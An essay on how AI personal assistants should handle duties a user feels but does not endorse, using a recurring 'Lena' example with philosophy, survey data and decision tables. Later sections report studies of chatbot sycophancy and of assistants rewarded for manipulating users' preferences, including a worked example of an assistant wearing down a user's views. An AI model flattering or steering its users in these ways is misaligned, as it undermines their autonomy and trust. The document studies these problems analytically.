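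Bennett thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when his experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. But Bennett doesn't give sympathy a "blank cheque." A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still hand the child over. Principles also help people behave decently when they are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone.

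His most disturbing example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps and regarded mass murder as a painful duty. Himmler told his generals to keep their human feelings while acting against them, and praised them for doing so. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to an inner division. Anyone who always sides with the motive a person endorses would have to favor Himmler's principles over his nausea.

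Huck feels obliged to turn Jim in and accepts that obligation, so his case shows that someone can feel a duty strongly, accept it sincerely, and be badly wrong. He has never questioned the rules about property, which makes him in some ways closer to Lena 4 than to Lena 2. His case doesn't show that people should trust the obligations they reject, because Huck saves Jim out of affection, which isn't an obligation. The nearest equivalent for Lena 2 would be a reluctance she disapproves of. Perhaps she drags her feet every Sunday and calls it laziness, when in fact her father belittles her at lunch and she has noticed more of it than she admits.

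Guilt doesn't help Huck decide either. Back on the raft, he realizes that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He later concludes that "a person's conscience ain't got no sense" after feeling guilty about something he didn't do.

### Rejecting a duty because it is inconvenient

In the reverse of Huck's case, someone argues himself out of a duty he really has. Lena's brother is supposed to visit their father on Wednesdays. In September he joins a soccer team that plays on Wednesdays, and by October he has decided that weekday visits only tire their father. He still feels a twinge of guilt when he drives past the exit for their father's house, so he feels a duty he doesn't endorse, exactly as Lena 3 does.

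In this case, the felt obligation may be the better motive. If their father has said how much he looks forward to Wednesdays, the twinge is a response to something the brother's argument leaves out. Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a natural tendency to quibble with the strict laws of duty and adjust them to suit our wishes. Mill's remark about feelings that keep producing arguments also applies to a wish to play soccer.

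A convenient conclusion can still be sincere, though. Weekday visits may well tire their father. Lena 3 also gains a free Sunday from her conclusion, so if convenience were enough to discredit the brother's verdict, it would discredit hers too. A more informative test is to change what is convenient and see whether the verdict changes. If the team moves to Thursdays and the brother still thinks Wednesday visits are tiring, he probably believes it. Another test is whether he thinks Lena may skip her Sundays for the same reason. If he thinks she may not, he is making an exception for himself.

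Lena 3 could imagine that her father lived next door and lunch took forty minutes. If she would still think she had no duty to go every week, she objects to the duty itself rather than the train journey. If she would change her mind, the case is less clear, because how burdensome a duty is can affect whether a person has it.

### Reading one's own morality into other people

Anyone who wants to correct the wife's or the brother's verdict has to decide which of that person's motives are really their own. Psychologists have studied how people make these judgments by asking them about a person's "true self," the deepest and most essential part of that person.

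In the first of three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), 130 people read about someone whose behavior had changed, such as a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. Participants were more likely to see the true self in changes for the better. In the second, 201 people read about changes that liberals or conservatives would approve of, such as becoming concerned about global warming or becoming religious. Participants tended to see the true self emerging in the changes that matched their own politics.

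The third study was about a conflict between belief and feeling. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues summarize it in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (2018). A man believes that homosexuality is wrong but desires other men. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, and conservatives the belief. Both groups read about the same man, so the difference came from the readers.

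Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. Out of four changes of each kind, participants attributed an average of 2.72 improvements to the true self, 2.14 changes for the worse and 1.46 neutral changes, such as switching from cats to dogs. The results for politics, on a nine-point scale, were:

| | Changes that liberals favor | Changes that conservatives favor |
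|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect of moral improvement was about half as large as in the original study, but the effect of politics was far larger, rising from 0.04 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the exceptions in Lee and Feldman's detailed results, 59 percent of participants attributed a boss's change for the worse to the true self, compared with 44 percent for the change for the better. Participants also saw slightly more of the true self in changes that fit social norms. Visiting one's father fits those norms very well, so observers may be a little too ready to call Lena's visits authentic.

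Lee and Feldman didn't repeat the third study, though De Freitas and colleagues also cite *Normative judgments and individual essence* for the result about same-sex desire.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the belief in a good true self depends on optimism or on culture. Among 280 Americans, those who thought worst of humanity expected people to slip back into bad behavior, but they still saw more of the true self in improvements (5.92 on a nine-point scale) than in deteriorations (4.10). The researchers then recruited 133 people in the United States, 266 in Colombia, 170 in Singapore and 143 in Russia. Participants in all four attributed good changes to the true self more than bad ones, and the gap didn't differ significantly between countries.

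These samples are narrower than the list of countries suggests. Outside the United States, the researchers recruited only at universities, and an attention check excluded 68 of the 170 participants in Singapore. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, a critic objected that such participants have had too much Western-style schooling, and pointed to Romanian villagers who regard some people as bad deep down. The psychologist Nina Strohminger replied there that she and her colleagues claim only that the pattern holds across several quite different cultures, and the evidence does support that.

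In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) uses this research to challenge the example that made Frankfurt's theory so persuasive. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving isn't part of her true self. But suppose instead that Sandra is repelled by heroin and wishes she weren't, because all her friends use it. She rejects her aversion just as firmly, yet people tend to think it is part of her true self. They seem to be reacting to the heroin and not to what Sandra rejects. In a third version, Sandra longs to study one subject but concludes on reflection that she should study another, and readers have no reason to prefer either subject. Knobe reports that people then tend to locate her true self in the longing, the opposite of what Frankfurt or Watson would predict.

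This makes our intuitions about the unwilling addict weaker evidence for Frankfurt's and Watson's views than they seemed. It doesn't refute those views, since the public could be wrong about what makes a motive someone's own.

When a company hires people to label which of a user's motives are authentic, the annotators' own moral views can also affect the labels. An annotator who thinks daughters should visit will tend to see Lena 3's guilt as part of who she really is, while one who prizes independence will tend to see it as something her parents instilled in her. Asking what Lena "values" instead wouldn't avoid the problem, because Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) found that observers' moral views affect that judgment too.

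High agreement among annotators wouldn't be reassuring. Suppose that 70 percent of them believe daughters should visit, and that each one labels Lena 3 by that belief alone. Two annotators chosen at random would agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

If 95 percent held the belief, any two annotators would agree about 90 percent of the time. The company might take this agreement as a sign that the labels are reliable, although nobody had learned anything about Lena. A better check would be to reverse the case, as Knobe does with Sandra. The annotators could read about a woman who feels guilty whenever she *does* visit her father, because her in-laws taught her that wives stay home on Sundays. She rejects this guilt. If the annotators call her guilt alien and Lena 3's authentic, they are labeling by their own views about families.

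Lena 3 may have the same bias about herself. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in *The True Self* (2017) that people think of their true selves as good, so when she says the guilt isn't really her, she may mostly mean that she disapproves of it. This is much less of a problem for an assistant meant to learn what she endorses, because her disapproval is what it is trying to learn.

### Conditions on history, pressure and time

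A designer who distrusts outsiders' moral views might prefer conditions that don't depend on what the duty is. Under one such condition, the designer would accept a person's verdict if nothing in her past had damaged her ability to question it. This would rule out the verdict of Mele's Beth, who woke up with a colleague's values, but not that of Lena's brother, who had an ordinary upbringing and has reasoned badly since September.

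Another condition would accept only verdicts that people reach without pressure from others. This would rule out the verdict of a wife who says she is content because her husband is listening. But Huck is alone with his conscience when he decides to turn Jim in, and he stops because Jim calls across the water about friendship. If Huck had made his final decision alone, as this condition seems to recommend, he might have sent Jim back to slavery.

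A designer could also wait to see whether a verdict lasts. This would filter out what Lena says in the hour after a phone call with her father, but not the deferential wife's verdict, which might stay the same for forty years.

Requiring all three conditions would be stricter, but the brother could still meet them in time. If he is still playing soccer in ten years, he will have had an ordinary upbringing, no pressure from anyone, and a decade of settled conviction. Requiring all three would also reject some good verdicts. Owen was enthusiastic about the war at first and came to doubt it while living through it, so he would fail the stability test and probably the pressure test.

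## What a preference learner should do with an unendorsed duty

No conditions can guarantee that Lena 3 was right to reject her duty, but her assistant still has to plan next Sunday. Suppose her father has moved two hours away and a friend has proposed a weekly hike. The assistant has learned that Lena 3 rejects the duty and that Lena 4 has never considered it. It could follow any of five policies.

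| Policy | Plan for Lena 3 | Plan for Lena 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the duty as a preference | Train | Train |
| Ignore the duty | Hike | Hike |
| Ignore the duty, but count the guilt as a cost | Hike, unless guilt would spoil it | Hike, unless guilt would spoil it |
| Treat the duty as a constraint until she lifts it | Train, until she says otherwise | Train, until she says otherwise |
| Treat the duty as evidence of what she owes others | Depends on what her father needs | Depends on what her father needs |

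Each policy gives both women the same plan, although only one of them has reached a verdict. This is a reason to doubt that any single policy is adequate.

Counting the duty as a preference is the most modest of the five options. Lena 3 knows her own mind and still takes the train, so an assistant that books her ticket defers to what she does and leaves the philosophical question to her. But her father's move might have been her chance to cut back, and an assistant that finds her a cheap season ticket takes that chance away. For Lena 4, the worst result is that the question goes unasked, perhaps for thirty years.

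The case for ignoring the duty is that Lena 3 has already considered it and rejected it. Frankfurt would add that a motive she has disowned isn't even a weak reason for going. But she will still have the motive on Sunday morning. She may cancel on her friend at the last minute, take a later train, and feel bad about both her friend and her father. With Lena 4, the policy treats a missing verdict as a rejection, and her father eats alone as a result.

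Watson points out that frustrated desires hurt, which supports counting guilt as a harm. If missing lunch would ruin Lena 3's hike, a good plan should take that into account. But other people can increase her guilt. If her father sulks for longer, the assistant will schedule more visits. A navigation app that planned around guilt in this way would send the man with scrupulosity back along the same road a fourth time. An assistant can also reduce guilt by soothing it, but Lena 4 might then lose the feeling before she had examined what it was about.

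A constraint that Lena can lift leaves the decision to her and guards against the mistake that is harder to undo. Lena 4 can stop visiting next month, but if her father dies in the spring, she can't make up the Sunday visits she missed in the winter. However, the policy only works if she is willing to lift the constraint. Lena 3 may be too ashamed to type that instruction, and the deferential wife in Hill's example never would.

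The reason to treat the duty as evidence is that many norms exist because somebody needs them. Lena's sense of duty concerns her father, and the assistant might discover that he needs company but doesn't mind which day it comes. At its worst, this policy would give weight to claims that nobody really has. Huck felt guilty about Jim's owner, and an assistant that took his guilt as evidence would have weighed her property rights against Jim's freedom. The error in Lena 3's case is subtler. She has already considered her father's needs, so an assistant that treats her guilt as fresh evidence may count them twice.

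For Lena 3, her own verdict should decide the default plan, and her guilt should affect only how she moves to it. For example, she might begin with alternate Sundays and a phone call at noon. For Lena 4, the constraint is the best stopgap, as long as the assistant asks her about it soon. If it never asks, the constraint has the same practical effect as counting the duty as a preference.

### Whether to ask Lena 4

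Asking takes some of Lena's time and may unsettle her, so it needs to be worth the trouble. The following values are invented and cover only what matters to Lena.

| | She would endorse the duty | She would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the visit | 10 | −4 |
| Drop the visit | −12 | 3 |

Asking costs 1 and reveals which column she is in. If the assistant thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she would endorse the duty, the expected values are

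$$\text{keep: } 0.3(10) + 0.7(-4) = 0.2$$

$$\text{drop: } 0.3(-12) + 0.7(3) = -1.5$$

$$\text{ask: } 0.3(10) + 0.7(3) - 1 = 4.1$$

Asking is clearly best. If the assistant couldn't ask, it should keep the visit, even though she would probably reject the duty, because the loss from wrongly dropping a visit is 22, compared with only 7 for wrongly keeping one.

Asking is better than dropping the visit even when Lena is quite unlikely to endorse the duty. If she would reject it, asking leads to the same free Sunday as dropping the visit but wastes 1. If she would endorse it, asking saves 22. So asking is better than dropping when the chance of endorsement, $p$, is above 1 in 22 ($22p > 1$). Asking is also better than keeping the visit when $p$ is below 6 in 7. The assistant should therefore ask unless it is already fairly sure of the answer.

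These figures assume that her answer is correct, but Lena 4 has no view to report and may invent one. If her answer matches what she would conclude after proper thought 80 percent of the time, the value of asking and then doing as she says falls to 1.8. If it matches less than about 66 percent of the time, keeping the visit without asking is better. A hurried question could easily produce answers that unreliable, so the wording and timing matter a great deal. The deduction of 1 for asking also covers only one question. An assistant that raised the subject every Friday would soon cancel out the gain, and might talk her into a grievance she didn't have.

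### Adding her father

The table leaves out the visit's value to Lena's father. The −12 for dropping a duty she endorses reflects only her regret. Suppose a visit is worth $f$ to him on the same scale, whether or not she endorses the duty. We then add $f$ to both values for keeping the duty.

| Value to her father | Keep | Drop | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −1.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5.2 | −1.5 | 5.6 |
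| 8 | 8.2 | −1.5 | 7.2 |

When $f$ is 8, asking Lena is no longer worthwhile. Even if she rejects the duty, a visit scores 4 and a free Sunday scores 3, so the assistant would keep the visit whatever she said. The same is true whenever $f$ is above 7.

This result is alarming for a system that is supposed to work for Lena, because it means that if her father is lonely enough, his needs determine how she spends her Sundays and the system has no reason to consult her. But the calculation leaves out other ways of meeting those needs. Suppose her brother could go in her place, which would be worth 6 to their father instead of 8. If she rejects the duty, staying home while her brother visits is worth $3 + 6 = 9$, compared with 4 for going herself. Asking her is then worth 10.7, compared with 8.2 for keeping the visit. Taking the father's interests seriously makes it more valuable to look for other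 ways of meeting them, and once there is one, Lena's answer can again change what the system should do.

The assistant doesn't know $f$. It has Lena's impression of how much the visits mean to him, and she may overestimate this because she feels guilty or underestimate it because she wants to go hiking.

### What her father could object to

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone should add up people's preferences in this way. The sum requires measuring Lena's Sunday and her father's lunch on a common scale, and they argue that any such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. They instead propose a contractualist approach, in which developers align each kind of AI system with norms that the people it affects could agree on.

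For a personal assistant, the proposal works roughly as follows.

1. A good assistant mainly serves its user. It doesn't presume to know what she values, and when a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best.
2. It serves her within limits, and avoids harming or endangering other people.
3. The people affected negotiate those limits for a whole class of systems, so that they don't have to bargain over every case.
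4. Where they haven't reached an agreement, the system follows the norms they would hypothetically agree to.
5. The norms must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

This approach helps explain why a duty can bind someone who doesn't endorse it. Suppose Lena promised her father weekly visits, and he turned down an apartment near his sister because of that promise. She later decides the promise was sentimental nonsense. Her father could reasonably reject a rule that let people cancel promises by changing their minds, because it wouldn't protect anyone who had relied on a promise. Whether Lena is bound depends on how the possible rules would affect them both, and her approval doesn't settle that. She may still have good grounds for release, such as a job that makes the journey impossible.

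The same test can free a person from a duty she does endorse. A daughter could reasonably reject a rule that required daughters, but not sons, to give up every Sunday for life, even if Lena 2 accepts it.

How Lena's assistant may treat her father is a separate question from what she owes him. He could reasonably object if it sent him invented excuses, and so could she if it enforced his claims against her, since she pays for it. They might both accept an assistant that helps her stay home, doesn't lie to him about it, and tells her once if it knows he is counting on her for something. Being stricter about deceit than about absence seems right for software that can't tell how much she owes him.

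The proposal has some difficulties. One version of contractualism requires only that everyone gain compared with a fair starting point for bargaining, so an elderly man with little to offer could do badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean toward versions in which people owe one another reasons, where his loneliness counts even if he has nothing to trade. But somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable, and what people would agree to depends on the conditions we imagine, much as idealized preferences do.

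Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing norms are oppressive, so a developer can't simply adopt whatever most people accept. They suggest that when developers collect judgments about harm, they could give more weight to the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. For family duties, that might mean recruiting elderly parents and the adult children who look after them. Nobody has yet built such an assistant this way, and the two groups may not agree.

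### Whose side the assistant takes

An assistant can't respect the father's claims if it overlooks him, and chatbots often side with the user. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study social sycophancy, in which a model affirms users' actions and self-image when it shouldn't. In one test, they gave models pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The models should have reached opposite verdicts, but they cleared both narrators in 62.9 percent of the pairs. When an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 75 percent of the time.

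The forum's verdict came from the top-rated reply to each post, which is a crude standard for questions about family. The paired posts are better evidence because they don't depend on the forum being right. A model like this might agree that Lena 4 deserved her Sundays back if she complained about them one evening, then might praise her devotion if she wrote the next day that she really ought to go.

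Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarize earlier work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that leading models endorse users' actions far more often than people do. In Cheng's experiments, sycophantic answers made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but people still rated the sycophantic models more highly. Lena's brother, too, would probably like being told that weekday visits tire their father.

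Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested a remedy that resembles the contractualist proposal. A model lists the people its advice could affect, then simulates whether each would veto a possible response. If a user asks whether to let AI write his conference reviews, for example, the model considers the papers' authors, the person overseeing the reviews, and the user's partner. Training then favors responses that nobody vetoes. This reduced the share of conflicts in which a model cleared both narrators from 62.9 to 26.6 percent, and the share in which it sided with a user who was in the wrong from 75 to 34.1 percent.

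These are large improvements, but the researchers trained relatively small models, not the most capable assistants. The simulated father is also only a model's idea of the real one, and might veto every missed lunch when the real father would rather be at the café. The method classifies each response as either endorsing the user or pushing back, so it has no separate category for a suggestion such as having Lena alternate Sundays with her brother. After training, models also sometimes answered as an affected person and described their own hurt feelings. If Lena's assistant wrote to her as her wounded father, it would put her under the very pressure she wants to escape. The researchers corrected this problem with another round of training.

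In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that human ratings account for less of the inappropriate agreement than many researchers had assumed. In three datasets of human comparisons, raters preferred the more validating response only slightly more often than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. But for claims about morals and relationships that the grading model judged invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. A developer's choice of raters could therefore affect whether Lena's assistant flatters her about her father.

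Personal information had a clearer effect. When the researchers put a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The users were synthetic, and each model gave only one response to each message, so the effect over months of real use could be larger or smaller. Lena 3's assistant needs a profile showing that she rejects the duty, but that profile may also make it quicker to agree with her when she is wrong about her father. As a precaution, a model could assess what her father needs before it is given her opinion of the visits.

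### Changing what Lena endorses

An assistant can change what Lena endorses, and its training may reward it for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to keep going. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and she endorses this outcome even though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

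To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues let a person's state of mind, $\theta$, change in response to what the AI does. Each state of mind comes with its own reward function, so a designer has to choose which one judges each action. One natural choice is to judge every moment by the person's state of mind at that moment:

$$U = R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_T}(a_T)$$

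Here $T$ is the number of weeks the system plans for, $a_1$ is what it does in the first week, and $\theta_1$ is the person's state of mind then. (The full version also takes the person's situation into account.) This can reward the system for changing the person's mind, even though it sounds respectful.

For example, suppose that Lena 2 gives each week with a visit a score of 5, because she believes in the visits but finds the longer journey tiring. The assistant could spend two weeks sending her messages about how much she sacrifices. Those weeks would be miserable, at −6 each, but she would then reject the duty and give every free Sunday an 8. Over $T$ weeks, leaving her alone earns $5T$ and changing her mind earns

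$$-12 + 8(T - 2) = 8T - 28$$

so changing her mind pays off from the tenth week. Once she has changed, the assistant can truthfully report that it is satisfying preferences she endorses. Nobody has to intend this. It is enough that training rewards high scores and that the system finds messages that raise them. If persuading Lena 3 to accept her duty were easier than helping her out of it, the same incentive would work in the other direction.

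Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably remove this incentive, because some kinds of influence raise the reward immediately. For example, a comforting message on Saturday night might get a high rating within a minute.

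They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. These five illustrate the choice for Lena:

| Whose judgment counts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Lena's, week by week | The assistant gains by moving her to views that are easier to satisfy |
| Lena's at the end | Her earlier objections to being influenced don't count at all |
| Lena's at the start | It may steer her back to the duty after she has legitimately changed her mind |
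| Lena's as it would have developed without the assistant | It can't aim to help her think better than she would have alone |
| That of every Lena she could become | It may do only what all of them prefer to having no assistant |

The last option is the safest against manipulation. It would allow a cheaper train ticket, because Lena would welcome one whatever she thought of the duty. But it has the same drawback as Kanwal and Tran's baseline, because the assistant couldn't help Lena 3 stop visiting unless a Lena who believed in the duty would also approve.

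*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually turns its own objectives into its users' preferences. A company that earned a commission on train tickets would profit if Lena came to believe in weekly visits. The paper raises this as a risk but doesn't measure how often it happens.

Some early evidence suggests that the incentive may be weak in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined responses that could disempower users, such as directly answering someone who hands over a value judgment instead of bringing her back to her own values. Users sometimes rated such interactions favorably. But when the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write many responses and used a standard preference model to pick the best, the preference model did not strongly favor disempowering ones. They caution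 that ordinary training may still not reduce the problem enough if preference data mostly captures momentary satisfaction. Lena 4 might well be grateful to an assistant that simply told her to stop going.

Lena could also have a say in how her views may change. Franklin and colleagues call wishes about how one's preferences change preference-change preferences, and treat them separately from preferences about what one's preferences should be. Someone might be happy to be free of a duty and still object to an assistant that wore down her resistance with well-timed messages. The assistant could ask Lena what kind of help she wants before bringing up Sundays. She might welcome facts about her father and suggestions for sharing the visits, but not interpretations of her guilt. It is easier to agree on this before either answer about the visits starts to look like the right one.

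### The developers' published rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and these bear on several of the choices above. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Lena may not want to learn the train timetable. Her relying on an assistant every Sunday night to reassure her that she is a good daughter would be harder to justify. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that different ways of reflecting can lead to different conclusions, and the constitution doesn't specify which way counts.

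The standard applies to how much people depend on Claude and doesn't limit Claude to serving the motives they endorse. On decisions within a user's own life, Claude may voice concerns but should respect her choice, and it should consider her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. So if Lena 3 asks for a ticket, Claude could mention that she had wanted to cut back, and then book it.

Askell and Carlsmith also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user requests, which counts against clearing Lena 4's Sundays without being told to. They want Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they list unnecessary clarifying questions and moralizing at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance among its possible faults. An assistant could therefore ask Lena 4 about the visits once, at a sensible moment, but not every Friday.

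Lena's father's interests count too. The constitution distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows from others whose interests it should still take into account. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. How much weight a harm deserves depends partly on how severe and reversible it is. One missed lunch is a minor harm, but ending visits without warning is more serious if her father relies on them for his medicine.

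Claude also shouldn't tell white lies, so it couldn't write to him in its own name that Lena has a cold when she is out hiking. Whether Claude should help her write the excuse herself depends on the constitution's principles about harm, because its honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced OpenAI's rule change of October 29, 2026, a new version built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another value, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care, also one of the five, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. The update also explains how a model should use conversations and memories as evidence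 of what someone wants.

Human agency favors helping Lena 3 act on her verdict, and care requires some attention to her father. The reference to social norms is more ambiguous. It might rule out sending him a curt automated cancellation if it concerns the assistant's own conduct, but a model that took it to include the norm that daughters visit their fathers would be enforcing the duty she has rejected. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), included maximizing users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Lena 4 is a difficult case because a question meant to increase her agency could also push her toward an answer.

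Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that the company wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. It doesn't want them to pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously. That weighs against an assistant appointing itself her father's advocate.

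These documents describe what the companies intend, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always live up to its constitution. But on a plain reading of both, if Lena 3 writes "clear my Sundays," her assistant should clear them and mention that her father expects her to bring his prescription this week.
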